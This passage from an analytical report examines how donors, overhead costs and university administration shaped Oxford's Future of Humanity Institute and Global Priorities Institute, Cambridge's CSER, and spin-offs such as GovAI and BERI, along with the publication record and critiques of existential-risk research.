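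The six awards in the table total nearly £14 million. At Hutchinson's estimate of £5 million to endow one post, that would have paid for fewer than three permanent researchers. Instead, the money helped GPI employ about fifteen people at once, but left it with nothing permanent. The choice was reasonable, because fifteen researchers can run workshops and train students in a way that three could not.

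### Smaller sums at Cambridge

CSER's funders have published too little to allow the same calculation. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported a project under Huw Price from October 2015 to September 2018, according to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Under this project grant, the researchers would start with a rough model of how to study and manage extreme risks from technology, test parts of it, and revise it based on what went wrong.

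Jaan Tallinn's early donation was more flexible. Some of it paid for grant applications, so its value depended partly on how much later funding it helped bring in. The size of his donation does not seem to be public.

The Future of Life Institute recommended $1 million for Cambridge in 2023, in connection with its support for Connelly's five-year post. Neither the institute nor the university seems to have announced what happened to any money left over when he left early.

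These sums are all much smaller than FHI's 2018 grant. That may have helped CSER in one respect, because the host university has longer to adjust when a centre grows by a few posts at a time.

### What a grant costs the host

How much a grant costs the host depends largely on what the funder will pay towards indirect costs. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits what a university can claim for these to 10% of a project's direct costs, so a project with $100 of direct costs can receive $110 at most. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) sets a similar limit. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator with roots in the same philanthropic circles.)

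Here is what that means for one researcher. A postdoc about halfway up Oxford's ordinary scale earns £43,984 and costs the university £56,430 with tax and pension contributions, according to the University of Oxford (2026). For overheads, the example uses the low end of the national range, the lower-quartile rates for 2025–26 in UKRI's *Funding assurance programme*. (UKRI is UK Research and Innovation.)

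| Item | Per year |
|---|---|
| Salary, tax and pension | £56,430 |
| Indirect costs | £57,503 |
| Office space | £7,328 |
| Full economic cost | £121,261 |
| Funder pays salary costs plus 10% | £62,073 |
| Left for the university | £59,188 |

The funder covers 51% of a researcher's full cost, which leaves the university about £59,000 short each year, or about £590,000 if the centre hires ten. A research council paying its usual 80% would leave the university about £24,000 short on the same researcher.

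The example probably exaggerates the real loss. Indirect rates are averages that include costs the university would have anyway, such as the vice-chancellor's salary. A centre can also budget some of its costs as direct costs. If the funder accepted the office space as a direct cost, for instance, the shortfall would drop to about £51,000. The published descriptions of FHI's and GPI's grants do not give the overheads paid on each, so outsiders cannot work out the actual shortfall.

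UK universities lose money on nearly all research. *Understanding low levels of FEC cost recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) found that universities recover about 70% of the full cost of research council projects, although the councils typically pay 80% of the approved budget. In England and Northern Ireland in 2024–25, universities recovered 66.6% of the cost of their research overall and 55.8% on work for UK charities, according to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026). Work for overseas charities is counted in a mixed category that includes industry, where universities recovered 76.5%.

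Cost recovery rates were similar when FHI was in trouble. Universities recovered 57% of the cost of charity-funded research in each year from 2019–20 to 2021–22, and 63% of the cost of EU-funded research, according to UKRI's *Research Financial Sustainability Data Pack* (2023). A grant with a 10% cap would therefore have been a poor deal for Oxford, but only slightly worse than the average grant from a British charity.

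Universities cover much of their research deficit with income from teaching. In 2024–25 they earned 147% of the cost of teaching overseas and other privately funded students, a surplus of £3.6 billion, and ran a deficit of £5.5 billion on research. King's College London's *University costing data must be better used to tackle financial crisis* reports that this arrangement becomes much less attractive if income from overseas students falls. A centre with fee-paying students can contribute to the teaching surplus, but FHI and GPI offered no degrees of their own, so they could only draw on it.

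Host universities also charge charities differently depending on how they award their money. Under the University of Reading's *Pricing policy*, a charity that awards grants by open competition need only pay the direct costs. When a charity commissions work or gives money without a competition, the university starts from at least 100% of the full cost, though it can make exceptions. Under a rule like this, a university would see a large grant that a centre's director arranged with a friendly foundation as an underpriced contract, even if the director thought it generous.

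The table leaves out some of the benefits to a host. Oxford philosophy's submission to REF 2021, the national research assessment, listed FHI and GPI among the faculty's major research centres. Universities receive public money according to how well they do in the REF. That money would have offset part of the cost of hosting the two institutes, though nobody has published how much they added to it.

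Cost recovery helps explain why a growing centre can be unwelcome, with hosts worrying more about each new post as it expands. It explains less well why the faculty treated FHI and GPI so differently, since the same donor funded both, presumably on similar terms. If overheads mattered, it was probably because FHI was bigger and each of its posts made more work for the office.

### After the collapse of FTX

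Ough describes the mood in Trajan House in the summer of 2022 as buoyant. When FTX failed that November, the longtermist organisations there lost a donor they had expected to give enormous sums. But Sandberg does not list FTX or Sam Bankman-Fried among FHI's major funders, so FHI seems to have lost expected funding more than existing funding.

Open Philanthropy kept funding GPI after FTX collapsed in November 2022. It recommended £2.07 million for GPI's operations in February 2023 and two more grants totalling £2.4 million that October, making 2023 its largest year of support for GPI. It may have been filling a gap left by other donors, but the grant descriptions do not mention FTX. CSER's $1 million from the Future of Life Institute also came after the collapse.

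Any damage to GPI from FTX's collapse therefore came slowly. Open Philanthropy lists no further grant to GPI after October 2023, and by late 2024 Vivalt was describing funding as tighter. A plausible explanation is that Open Philanthropy and a few other donors had to support many organisations that had been counting on FTX. There is no public record of anyone turning down GPI for that reason.

There are also faint signs that Open Philanthropy's priorities changed. In 2021 it classed its support for GPI as part of building a community of researchers on humanity's long-run future, but from August 2022 it classed GPI's grants under global catastrophic risks. The change may mean little, since foundations often rename their programmes and GPI received three grants under the new heading. But an institute that mostly did philosophy and economics might have found it harder to compete for those grants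 with groups working directly on pandemics or AI.

### Did the donors steer the research?

A few rich donors can shape a small field without telling anyone what to conclude, because they decide which centres exist, which teams grow and which subjects young researchers can find jobs in. When one donor provides four-fifths of a centre's major funding, the centre's staff also have a reason to avoid work that might discourage that donor.

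Open Philanthropy had views on what FHI should do. It described biosecurity expertise as a key gap in FHI's staff and gave a separate grant to hire Piers Millett to fill it. It was pleased that FHI was recruiting people with backgrounds in machine learning, and it listed researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism" among the institute's strengths. For the 2018 award, it named the teams the money was meant to expand. The donor and the institute also had close ties. Nick Beckstead, who investigated both the 2017 and 2018 grants for Open Philanthropy, had co-written an FHI report on technological risks in 2014.

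FHI replied that ordinary academic funding had influenced its research more than private donations had. Sandberg writes that in its early years FHI researched less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He also reprints a comment from that period whose writer blamed FHI's scattered output on its lack of unrestricted funds, and worried that private donors would hold that output against it.

The Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the 2017 grant for the same reason, because it would depend less on large academic grants and could hire more flexibly. After the 2018 grant, according to Sandberg, staff could start their own groups within FHI and run them with wide autonomy. He concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a larger amount. (FHI's biggest grant was for three years, so by his own standard it was not ideal.)

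FHI's answer is convincing about daily life at the institute but less so about the field as a whole. A researcher with two years' salary and no required topic has more freedom than one who owes an insurance company a report. But Sandberg himself describes Open Philanthropy as a foundation aligned with FHI's mission, and people who already agree with their donor will seldom notice a limit on what they can study. Researchers who wanted to study the same risks from very different starting points may never have had a post.

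Donors can also affect a centre's reputation. Ough writes that Elon Musk's donation was the first major funding for work on AI safety, and that his enthusiasm later became a hazard for FHI. A broad mix of funders offers some protection against this and against a single donor changing their mind.

Nobody has shown that a donor suppressed a result at any of these centres. This would be hard to show from grant databases, which omit projects that foundations turned down or researchers decided not to propose.

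## Publications, posts and reputation: the standing of this work in philosophy

Philosophers judge one another mainly by their papers, and papers in a few journals count for far more than the rest. *Noûs*, *Mind*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* are among the most respected general journals, and *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* have a similar standing in moral and political philosophy. All of them reject most submissions. One reader joked that extinction would make it even harder to get into *Noûs*, in a comment on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

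Appointment panels lean on these journals because a single post can attract hundreds of applicants, and nobody has time to read all their work.

In the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, panels read the submitted work themselves, and the rules barred them from considering the reputation of the journal. Papers and books made up 60% of a department's result, the effects of its research outside universities 25%, and its research environment 15%. A faculty could therefore gain from research that influenced the government, and FHI had plenty of such influence. Sandberg names eight of its researchers who were invited to present their work to the UK parliament. But each panel covers one subject, so a faculty that wants a good result in philosophy will normally hire philosophers.

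Some research on the long-term future fits well within academic philosophy. Population ethics concerns how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, and decision theory concerns how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Both were established parts of philosophy long before the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened.

"The Paralysis Argument", by GPI's Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, presents a puzzle that even a philosopher with no interest in existential risk could enjoy. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. But even a short drive changes who meets whom and when, so over the centuries it affects which people are born and what happens to them, including some terrible deaths. Mogensen and MacAskill ask whether anyone who takes this distinction seriously should therefore do as little as possible.

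Biosecurity, pandemic forecasting and machine learning are much harder for philosophers to assess. They may be able to tell that a forecast is clearly written, but they can't easily tell whether the model behind it is any good.

### How FHI's output changed

FHI published a great deal while it had little money. Between November 2005 and July 2007, with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, it produced 40 journal papers (about two a month), 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg says FHI's papers had to be "academically legible" during this period.

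More money loosened this constraint. FHI's researchers still wrote for journals, but often outside philosophy. For example, they published an estimate of the natural risk of human extinction in *Scientific Reports* and work on the governance of global risks in *Global Policy*. When AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, people from FHI began presenting papers at AI conferences, which computer scientists take seriously. FHI was earning a reputation in several fields, but the philosophy faculty that employed its staff could confidently judge only its work in philosophy.

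This mismatch was there from the start. Sandberg trained as a neuroscientist, but his job interview took place in the philosophers' Ryle Room. According to Ough, the panel hired him after he explained some neuroscience to its faculty members and showed that he was good at web design.

Senior appointments were more difficult. Sandberg writes that it was "nearly impossible" to arrange one for somebody whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI managed something similar in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to lead its work on AI governance. Sandberg also complains that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He says this practically blocked it from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

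These are one insider's recollections, and he gives no figures for rejected candidates. But GPI's trouble attracting economists to a philosophy faculty makes his account more believable. A faculty also has a legitimate reason to be cautious about appointing a senior scientist whose work it could not supervise.

### GPI's papers, journal by journal

GPI wanted its research to succeed by ordinary academic standards. *New releases*, a 2018 notice about its first philosophy fellowships, describes the job as doing research on global priorities and publishing it "in top academic journals". GPI also offered to look for teaching for fellows who wanted it, which was useful to those who would later apply for lectureships.

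The philosophy section of the Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists 55 journal papers, including several forthcoming. The list covers work by GPI staff and by outside contributors to its working paper series. In the table, a paper has a GPI author if the page marks at least one of its authors as staff.

| Journal | Papers listed | With a GPI author |
|---|---|---|
| *Philosophical Studies* | 7 | 7 |
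| *Noûs* | 6 | 5 |
| *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | 5 | 4 |
| *The Philosophical Quarterly* | 4 | 4 |
| *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* | 3 | 3 |
| *Philosophers' Imprint* | 3 | 2 |
| *The Journal of Philosophy* | 2 | 2 |
| *Ethics* | 2 | 2 |
| *Philosophy & Public Affairs* | 2 | 1 |
| *Mind* | 1 | 0 |
| Other journals | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 55 | 46 |

GPI's staff wrote or co-wrote 14 papers in the six journals named at the beginning of this section, a very good record for a small institute that lasted seven years. But it depended heavily on a few people. Mogensen and Hayden Wilkinson wrote or co-wrote 19 of the 46 papers by GPI authors.

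The subjects were also close to the centre of philosophy. GPI files 38 of the 55 papers under either future generations or decision theory and ethics, and only six under risks from AI.

The count is limited because GPI chose what to list, and nobody has published how many papers the same journals rejected. Another 25 items appear only as GPI working papers, some of which may never have been accepted by a journal. A few papers were probably started before their authors joined GPI or published after they left.

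The count shows that referees and editors accepted the work, but not what the Faculty of Philosophy thought of GPI, let alone why GPI closed. It also doesn't prove that FHI would have been safer with more papers in *Noûs*, although the contrast makes Ough's description of GPI as "more academically legible" than FHI seem fair.

GPI's economics list includes papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the best journals in the subject, but these are by affiliates at other universities rather than GPI's staff. This fits Vivalt's description of economics at GPI as a "stub".

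### Where the researchers went

GPI's closing page lists 14 placements for economists from its predoctoral programme. It has no such list for philosophers, so a reader has to look up each one separately.

David Thorstad is the clearest success. According to his CV, he finished a doctorate at Harvard in 2020, spent three years as a postdoctoral fellow at GPI, and became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University in August 2023. Jacob Barrett, another GPI philosopher, also went to Vanderbilt, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists their papers together.

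The *DPhil Placement Record* of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy shows people moving into this research as well as out of it. After his Oxford doctorate, Elliott Thornley took a GPI fellowship due to run from September 2023 to September 2027, two years past the institute's closure. Gary O'Brien, who worked on applied ethics, took two-year posts at Lingnan University in Hong Kong as a research assistant professor and a fellow of the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre.

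These cases show that an ordinary department would hire somebody from GPI, and that Oxford was still producing young philosophers who wanted to work on these subjects. Working out a success rate would require a full list of former fellows, including anyone who looked for an academic job and didn't find one.

### Measuring the wider field

Bostrom once pointed out that academics had published less on human extinction than on dung beetles. Researchers at CSER later tried to find out how much work on existential risk there was. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes a "living bibliography" of existential and global catastrophic risk that updates automatically every month.

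Researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction", "global catastrophe" and "end of the world". Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts and marked which publications were relevant. A relevant publication had to be about a risk that could kill roughly ten million people or more, cause civilisation to collapse or cause human extinction. The researchers used the volunteers' decisions to train a neural network that picks out promising new publications for people to check.

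By the end of August 2018, 51 volunteers had assessed 10,001 publications, and 2,313 of these had at least one vote for relevance. But the volunteers often disagreed. Of the 5,961 that two or more people had assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance and only 628 had two. Average agreement among the 1,722 was 56%, close to the 50% that results when one of two assessors votes yes and the other votes no.

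Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74%. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more typical of the field than others, and warn against neglecting the less typical ones. Eight of the 19 readers who assessed at least 500 publications worked at CSER, so the sample was not neutral. These readers could not agree on what belongs to the field, and a philosophy appointment panel would probably find it even harder to agree.

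More recently, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used the references in papers to map the field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They treated two documents as similar if they cited the same sources, giving less weight to sources that many other documents cited. Two papers that both cite an obscure study of crop failure are therefore more closely linked than two that both cite a book that many others cite.

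About half of the documents had little or no connection to the main group. Removing these and some irrelevant clusters (in medicine, for instance, an "existential risk" may be a threat to one patient) left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. AI was the largest topic, at about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change came second. Output grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though some of these mention the risks only in passing.

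Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is now "firmly established". Their figures support this if "established" means that many people use the field's terms. But they found no journal that serves the whole field. The two most common outlets, *Futures* and *AI & Society*, are not the journals in which philosophers build their reputations. GPI's list of 55 philosophy papers includes one in *AI & Society* and none in *Futures*.

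The search also missed much of the research on nuclear war, which is older than the field's vocabulary and often does not use the two search terms. Many AI safety researchers post their work on specialist forums rather than in journals, so it is unlikely to appear in a catalogue or come to an appointment panel's attention.

### Surveys about extinction

Nobody seems to have published a survey of professional philosophers' views on longtermism or human extinction. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, tried to organise one in 2021, with about 50 questions and open to students as well as professors. The post about it on Daily Nous drew several complaints from philosophers.

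One respondent to a survey of philosophers about human extinction asked whether agreeing that a world without humanity would be good meant that such a world would have some value in itself, or that it would be better than a world with people in it. Another thought that many questions required predictions nobody was qualified to make, and answered "neither agree nor disagree" to perhaps most of them. No results seem to have been published, and people who choose to spend 15 minutes on a survey about human extinction may not be typical philosophers.

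The evidence about the general public is better. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) reports experiments that Schubert and two other psychologists ran with members of the public and students. Most participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More of them did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Longtermists start from a judgement that many people don't share at first, although philosophers may be different.

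### Advocacy and narrowness

Critics have accused the field of mixing inquiry with advocacy, and FHI largely admitted it. Sandberg writes that FHI's approach favoured "field-building and a form of advocacy" once its researchers reached an important insight. They spoke to policymakers and entrepreneurs, and tried to persuade other academics to work on the same subjects.

Public health researchers and climate scientists also tell governments that risks are urgent. People who have done so may find it hard to conclude later that the risk is small. FHI did sometimes change its priorities. Around 2010, for example, it moved most of its effort away from human enhancement because the likely impact looked minor, even though public and academic interest was still high. But changing priorities in this way is easier than announcing that existential risk itself had been overrated.

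FHI also had less control over its public image than most philosophers need. Journalists liked its subjects, and one tabloid reported that robotic aliens were hibernating before returning to the universe. Sandberg says FHI often worried about getting too much coverage.

Two people inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, made a more detailed criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that a "techno-utopian" approach has dominated the study of existential risk. Its followers tend to combine longtermism with transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits) and a form of utilitarianism that values a larger population of happy people.

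Cremer and Kemp's argument starts from the definition of existential risk. If the term covers anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is. A person who hopes for trillions of people spread across the galaxy might count a small, stable, low-technology civilisation as a catastrophe, while somebody else might be happy to live in it. Cremer and Kemp think a small, unrepresentative group should not settle such questions for everyone. They want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of how it might happen, and the public to have more say in which risks to take.

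The bibliometric evidence supports part of this. Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of the publications, and around 75% of all authors are men, judging by their first names. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Many of those ten work at a few specialist organisations, and the field overlaps with effective altruism. (Kemp is a co-author of both bibliometric studies as well as *Democratising Risk*, so these are not entirely independent sources, but the team behind the 2025 study published its data and code.)

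Jehn and colleagues think men outnumber women in existential risk research partly because of the subjects in which the field began. Philosophy is one of those subjects, so a philosophy faculty would have weak grounds for objecting to the imbalance.

The charge of narrowness applies less to the field's topics. The literature began with fairly abstract discussions and now includes food security, pandemics and governance. Researchers also don't have to accept the contested definition. The CSER bibliography, for example, lists extinction and the collapse of civilisation as existential risks and does not mention lost potential. Both critics held posts at leading centres when they wrote, so the field was at least somewhat open to them.

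In her 2023 essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the moral philosopher Alice Crary traces longtermism to effective altruism, which she describes as a philanthropic programme inspired by utilitarianism. She argues that longtermism's supporters pay too little attention to present injustice and to the political system that produces it. Because she objects to their whole approach to ethics, more papers in *Noûs* are unlikely to change her opinion of their work.

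### Transhumanism and eugenics

Torres once worked within the field and wrote an introduction to existential risk for general readers in 2017, but now argues that longtermism is dangerous and that its ideas come from transhumanism and eugenics. Avital Balwit, a researcher at FHI, replied to these criticisms. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprints the full reply with objections inserted throughout, and points out that Balwit was defending the views of her boss, Bostrom.

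Existential risk research does have links to transhumanism. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Jehn and colleagues found a separate cluster of papers on transhumanism, and they think this is partly because many early researchers had direct connections to the movement.

Whether this amounts to eugenics depends on what the word means. Twentieth-century eugenics often involved governments deciding who could have children and sterilising people by force. Defenders of enhancement usually say they want individuals and parents to choose for themselves. Critics answer that many private choices, made under the same social pressures, could still lead to a society that treats some kinds of people as inferior. Bostrom's 1996 email, which Torres found, made this worry much harder to dismiss as abstract.

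But the history of the field doesn't settle whether its main concern is sound. Bertrand Russell and the atomic scientists were warning about threats to humanity decades before FHI existed, and someone who rejects transhumanism completely can still want to prevent a nuclear war. The criticism is stronger against the idea that humanity would lose something enormous if it never spread through space or changed its own nature.

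It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the field's standing among philosophers. The faculty has never said that it objected to transhumanism, and Bostrom's interest in the subject was already public when he founded FHI there.

### Criticism from inside GPI

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that longtermism is harder to reject than many critics say. These critics claim that it depends on utilitarianism or some other controversial moral view. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts about our power to help future people, has to accept some very unattractive principles. He thinks questioning those facts is more promising.

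Thorstad did so in a series of papers, several of which he worked on while employed at GPI. In "High Risk, Low Reward", published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, he questions the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. People who make this claim often believe that the risk is high, but Thorstad argues that a high risk makes the claim harder to defend.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, weighted by these chances, gives v(1 − r)/r.

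If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises that to 4.1 centuries. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds only a tenth of a century. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f centuries. Even removing all of it would add just one century, because the risks in later centuries remain.

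A longtermist can avoid this result by assuming that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Humanity would then have a long, safe future if it survived this century. Thorstad thinks longtermists have given too little evidence for this assumption. He also argues in *Ethics* that some well-known calculations exaggerate the benefits of reducing risk by ignoring other threats that could end humanity later.

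GPI does not seem to have held this against him. After he left for Vanderbilt he remained a senior research associate, and in 2025 he, Barrett and Greaves published *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection they edited. GPI also published work by sceptics from elsewhere. In a paper in its series, Richard Pettigrew asks whether longtermists should recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it.

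This is a good answer to the suspicion that GPI existed only to promote longtermism, but a weaker answer to Crary, since Thorstad mostly accepts comparing expected values and disputes the numbers. GPI researchers wrote four of the five key objections recommended on the PhilPapers page on longtermism. GPI may have been unusually willing to criticise its own ideas, or few philosophers elsewhere may have found longtermism interesting enough to argue against in detail.

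## Groups that moved outside the university

FHI's AI governance team left Oxford as a group in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). David Thorstad and Jacob Barrett, by contrast, each left GPI for a job at another university. GovAI's history since 2021 is the best available evidence of how the university had hindered and helped the team.

### How the AI governance team left

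GovAI grew out of a research group on the politics of AI that began at Yale in 2016. Allan Dafoe brought this work to FHI in 2017 as the Governance of AI Program, and it became a centre within the institute the following year. By 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Dafoe, its director, praised Oxford that year as a "rich intellectual environment" and mentioned growing links with the university's politics and computer science departments.

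Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior job. The university told the team that he could not hold posts at both places, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he kept his Oxford post. The team decided to become a non-profit. According to GovAI, it had already considered this, partly because a non-profit would involve much less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

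Sandberg, however, writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed. Both explanations could be true, since DeepMind's offer may have determined the timing of a move the team already found attractive.

GovAI also had more reason than Sandberg to avoid criticising the faculty. When it wrote its announcement, several FHI researchers were waiting for the university's permission to work with the new organisation. Sandberg wrote in the month FHI closed, when he had little reason to hold back criticism.

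The break with Oxford was gradual. Ben Garfinkel became GovAI's acting director while he was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team. When GovAI relaunched, it was in the same building as FHI. (University employees, including FHI's staff, were banned from the building's nap room, according to Ough.)

After GovAI left Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism provided "temporary fiscal sponsorship", which means that an existing charity receives a project's donations and handles its legal and financial affairs. GovAI was still leaving its sponsor, by then Effective Ventures, in 2024, so it was not fully independent for its first few years outside the university. Its new host was friendlier than Oxford and probably much faster.

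### GovAI's growth

The table compares GovAI's last full year at Oxford with two later years. The later figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 core researchers | 25 staff (May 2024) | 40 full-time staff (end of year) |
| Spending | – | $3.9 million | $11.9 million |
| Three-month fellows | – | 24 | 81 |
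| Output | 17 reports and academic papers | Over 60 items of all kinds in 15 months | 28 publications and 8 other items |

(The 2025 report gives the number of fellows as both 74 and 81. The higher number fits the percentage increase it reports.)

GovAI could not have grown like this at FHI under the hiring freeze, but some of the growth would probably have happened at any organisation that was free to hire. In 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety, and governments and companies suddenly wanted people who knew the subject, which GovAI had been working on for seven years.

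Leaving Oxford does not seem to have increased GovAI's publications per researcher. In 2020 it produced nearly two reports or papers per core researcher. In 2025 it listed 28 publications for a research team that grew from 11 to 17 during the year, which is about the same rate. The comparison is rough because both lists include work written largely by people outside GovAI.

The kind of work GovAI does has changed more than its rate of output. The 2020 report mentioned academic journals such as *International Organization* and the *Journal of Politics*. The 2025 report mentions hardly any, and gives much more space to training and to advising governments and AI companies. Markus Anderljung, one of GovAI's directors, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

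### Outside charities that help university groups

A centre can get some of the same freedom without leaving the university, and its researchers keep their jobs there. A donor gives money to an outside charity, which hires somebody or pays a bill on the centre's behalf. The money never enters the university's accounts, so nobody has to create a project code or approve a post.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch founded in 2017, specialises in administrative support for university research groups. BERI's *Mission* (2021) lists FHI, CSER and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI among its partners. According to the EA Forum post *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, BERI can hire a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, pay contractors abroad, or buy from a supplier that the university doesn't use.

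In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for BERI's work with the Berkeley centre, including a year's support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI can also receive donations for a university group, as it did in 2021 with a grant of about $17,000 for GovAI at FHI, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*.

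By early 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff. BERI says it has provided more than $6 million of support since 2017, at universities including Oxford, Stanford and MIT.

In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people it had worked with at universities, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more effort. One respondent described the university processes BERI replaced as "incredibly painful or impossible".

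These figures probably overstate how much BERI helped. It chose whom to ask, mostly people it had helped recently, and those who liked the service may have been more willing to reply. The respondents were also guessing about what would have happened otherwise. Still, if the true figure is even half the reported 35%, slow administration was preventing a good deal of research.

FHI was not the only centre to use BERI. CSER and the Berkeley centre did too, and neither of them is known to have had a serious dispute with its host. Slow hiring and purchasing seem to be common problems at universities, and a centre can operate despite them if its host still lets it appoint staff.

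The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative could not have rescued the Future of Humanity Institute, because an outside charity can pay a web developer but can't appoint a university research fellow or renew one's contract. A host university might welcome this help because it reduces paperwork, or it might dislike having people in its centre whom it had no part in choosing.

FHI had its own outside charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation. Little public information exists about what it did or how much it spent. Its former chief executive, Georg Arndt, had been a project manager at FHI and is now GovAI's chief of staff. The foundation did not stop FHI from shrinking, which is unsurprising if the faculty controlled appointments.

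### Forethought and GPI

The Forethought Foundation also operated alongside GPI but was never part of Oxford, so it did not have to leave. William MacAskill led the foundation, a project of Effective Ventures that supported global priorities research, including through a fellowship programme.

A commenter on the EA Forum thought GPI could hire only with Forethought's help, and said FHI had been trying the same thing. A former FHI employee replied that, as far as they knew, the university employed most or all of GPI's staff.

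GPI's job adverts support the employee's account, but GPI did have outside help. For example, Effective Ventures received Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant for GPI's operations. An outside charity could therefore have made GPI easier to run, and less work for the faculty, without employing GPI's researchers.

Forethought is now a separate organisation in Oxford and concentrates on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). It has continued since GPI closed but has not replaced it, because it no longer has the same broad interest in how to compare different ways of doing good.

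### Bostrom's new organisation

Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy, one of FHI's main subjects, is the study of how present actions might affect humanity's long-term future. The initiative became a registered company in August 2023, the same month Oxford's investigators cleared Bostrom and a few months before the faculty said it would not renew FHI's contracts. Bostrom or his colleagues were evidently preparing to work outside Oxford before the faculty's final decision became known.

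The company's first listed director was Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and GPI and gave his occupation as chief of staff. Bostrom is the company's founder and director of research, according to *Media resources and contact information*, a page on his website. This looks like the division of labour FHI's senior staff once proposed, with Bostrom leading the research and someone else managing the institute.

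The initiative seems to have published little about its size or funding. It gives Bostrom a place to work, but there is no sign yet of a group like the forty colleagues he worked and ate lunch with at FHI.

### Costs and benefits of independence

Independent organisations such as GovAI can set their own salaries, which FHI could not do. GovAI spent about 60% of its budget on staff in 2025, or roughly $7.1 million. It had around 35 full-time staff on average and 81 fellows who stayed for three months each, which makes about 55 years of work at $130,000 a year. An Oxford postdoc halfway up the ordinary scale costs about $73,000 a year, including tax and pension contributions. GovAI's figure also covers senior managers, visas, and staff in London and Washington, so GovAI doesn't necessarily pay twice as much for the same job.

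Donors have to pay the overheads of a group outside a university. In 2023 GovAI spent $1.1 million on overheads, equal to 44% of the $2.5 million it spent on staff and contractors. Open Philanthropy caps the overheads it pays to universities at 10%, so a host university would have to pay most of this. GovAI said that a non-profit would have much lower administrative overhead, but it may have meant paperwork more than money.

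GovAI has also had to set up services that a university already has. Its 2025 report lists 11 recent recruits to its operations staff, including a lawyer, an office manager and two hiring specialists. It arranges and pays for visas itself. Researchers who leave a university normally lose access to its library and journal subscriptions, though this probably matters less in AI governance, where many papers are free online.

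GovAI cannot award degrees, but it still received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, more than 200 for each place. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Some of the others go on to graduate school, so GovAI still needs universities to provide training that lasts longer than its three-month fellowships.

GovAI also relies on universities for some of its academic standing. In 2024 it counted several academics it did not officially employ as part of its core research team. Its current board includes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is still at Cambridge. A non-profit can gain credibility from such ties to several universities without needing their permission to hire.

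GovAI seems to have lost some access to public money. In 2020 it thanked the European Research Council, a public funder, and two private funders. In 2025 it thanked only foundations and individual donors. However, it may not have applied for public grants, which tend to be slow and to favour academic papers.

Oxford's refusal to let Dafoe hold two posts also had a benefit, because it avoided a conflict of interest. When GovAI announced that he would help to lead the new organisation while working at DeepMind, a reader asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies fairly. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was leading the organisation and Dafoe was an adviser. GovAI also said it did not accept money from private companies. These rules are sensible, but GovAI had to write and enforce them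 itself.

### The same donors, and an unusually strong team

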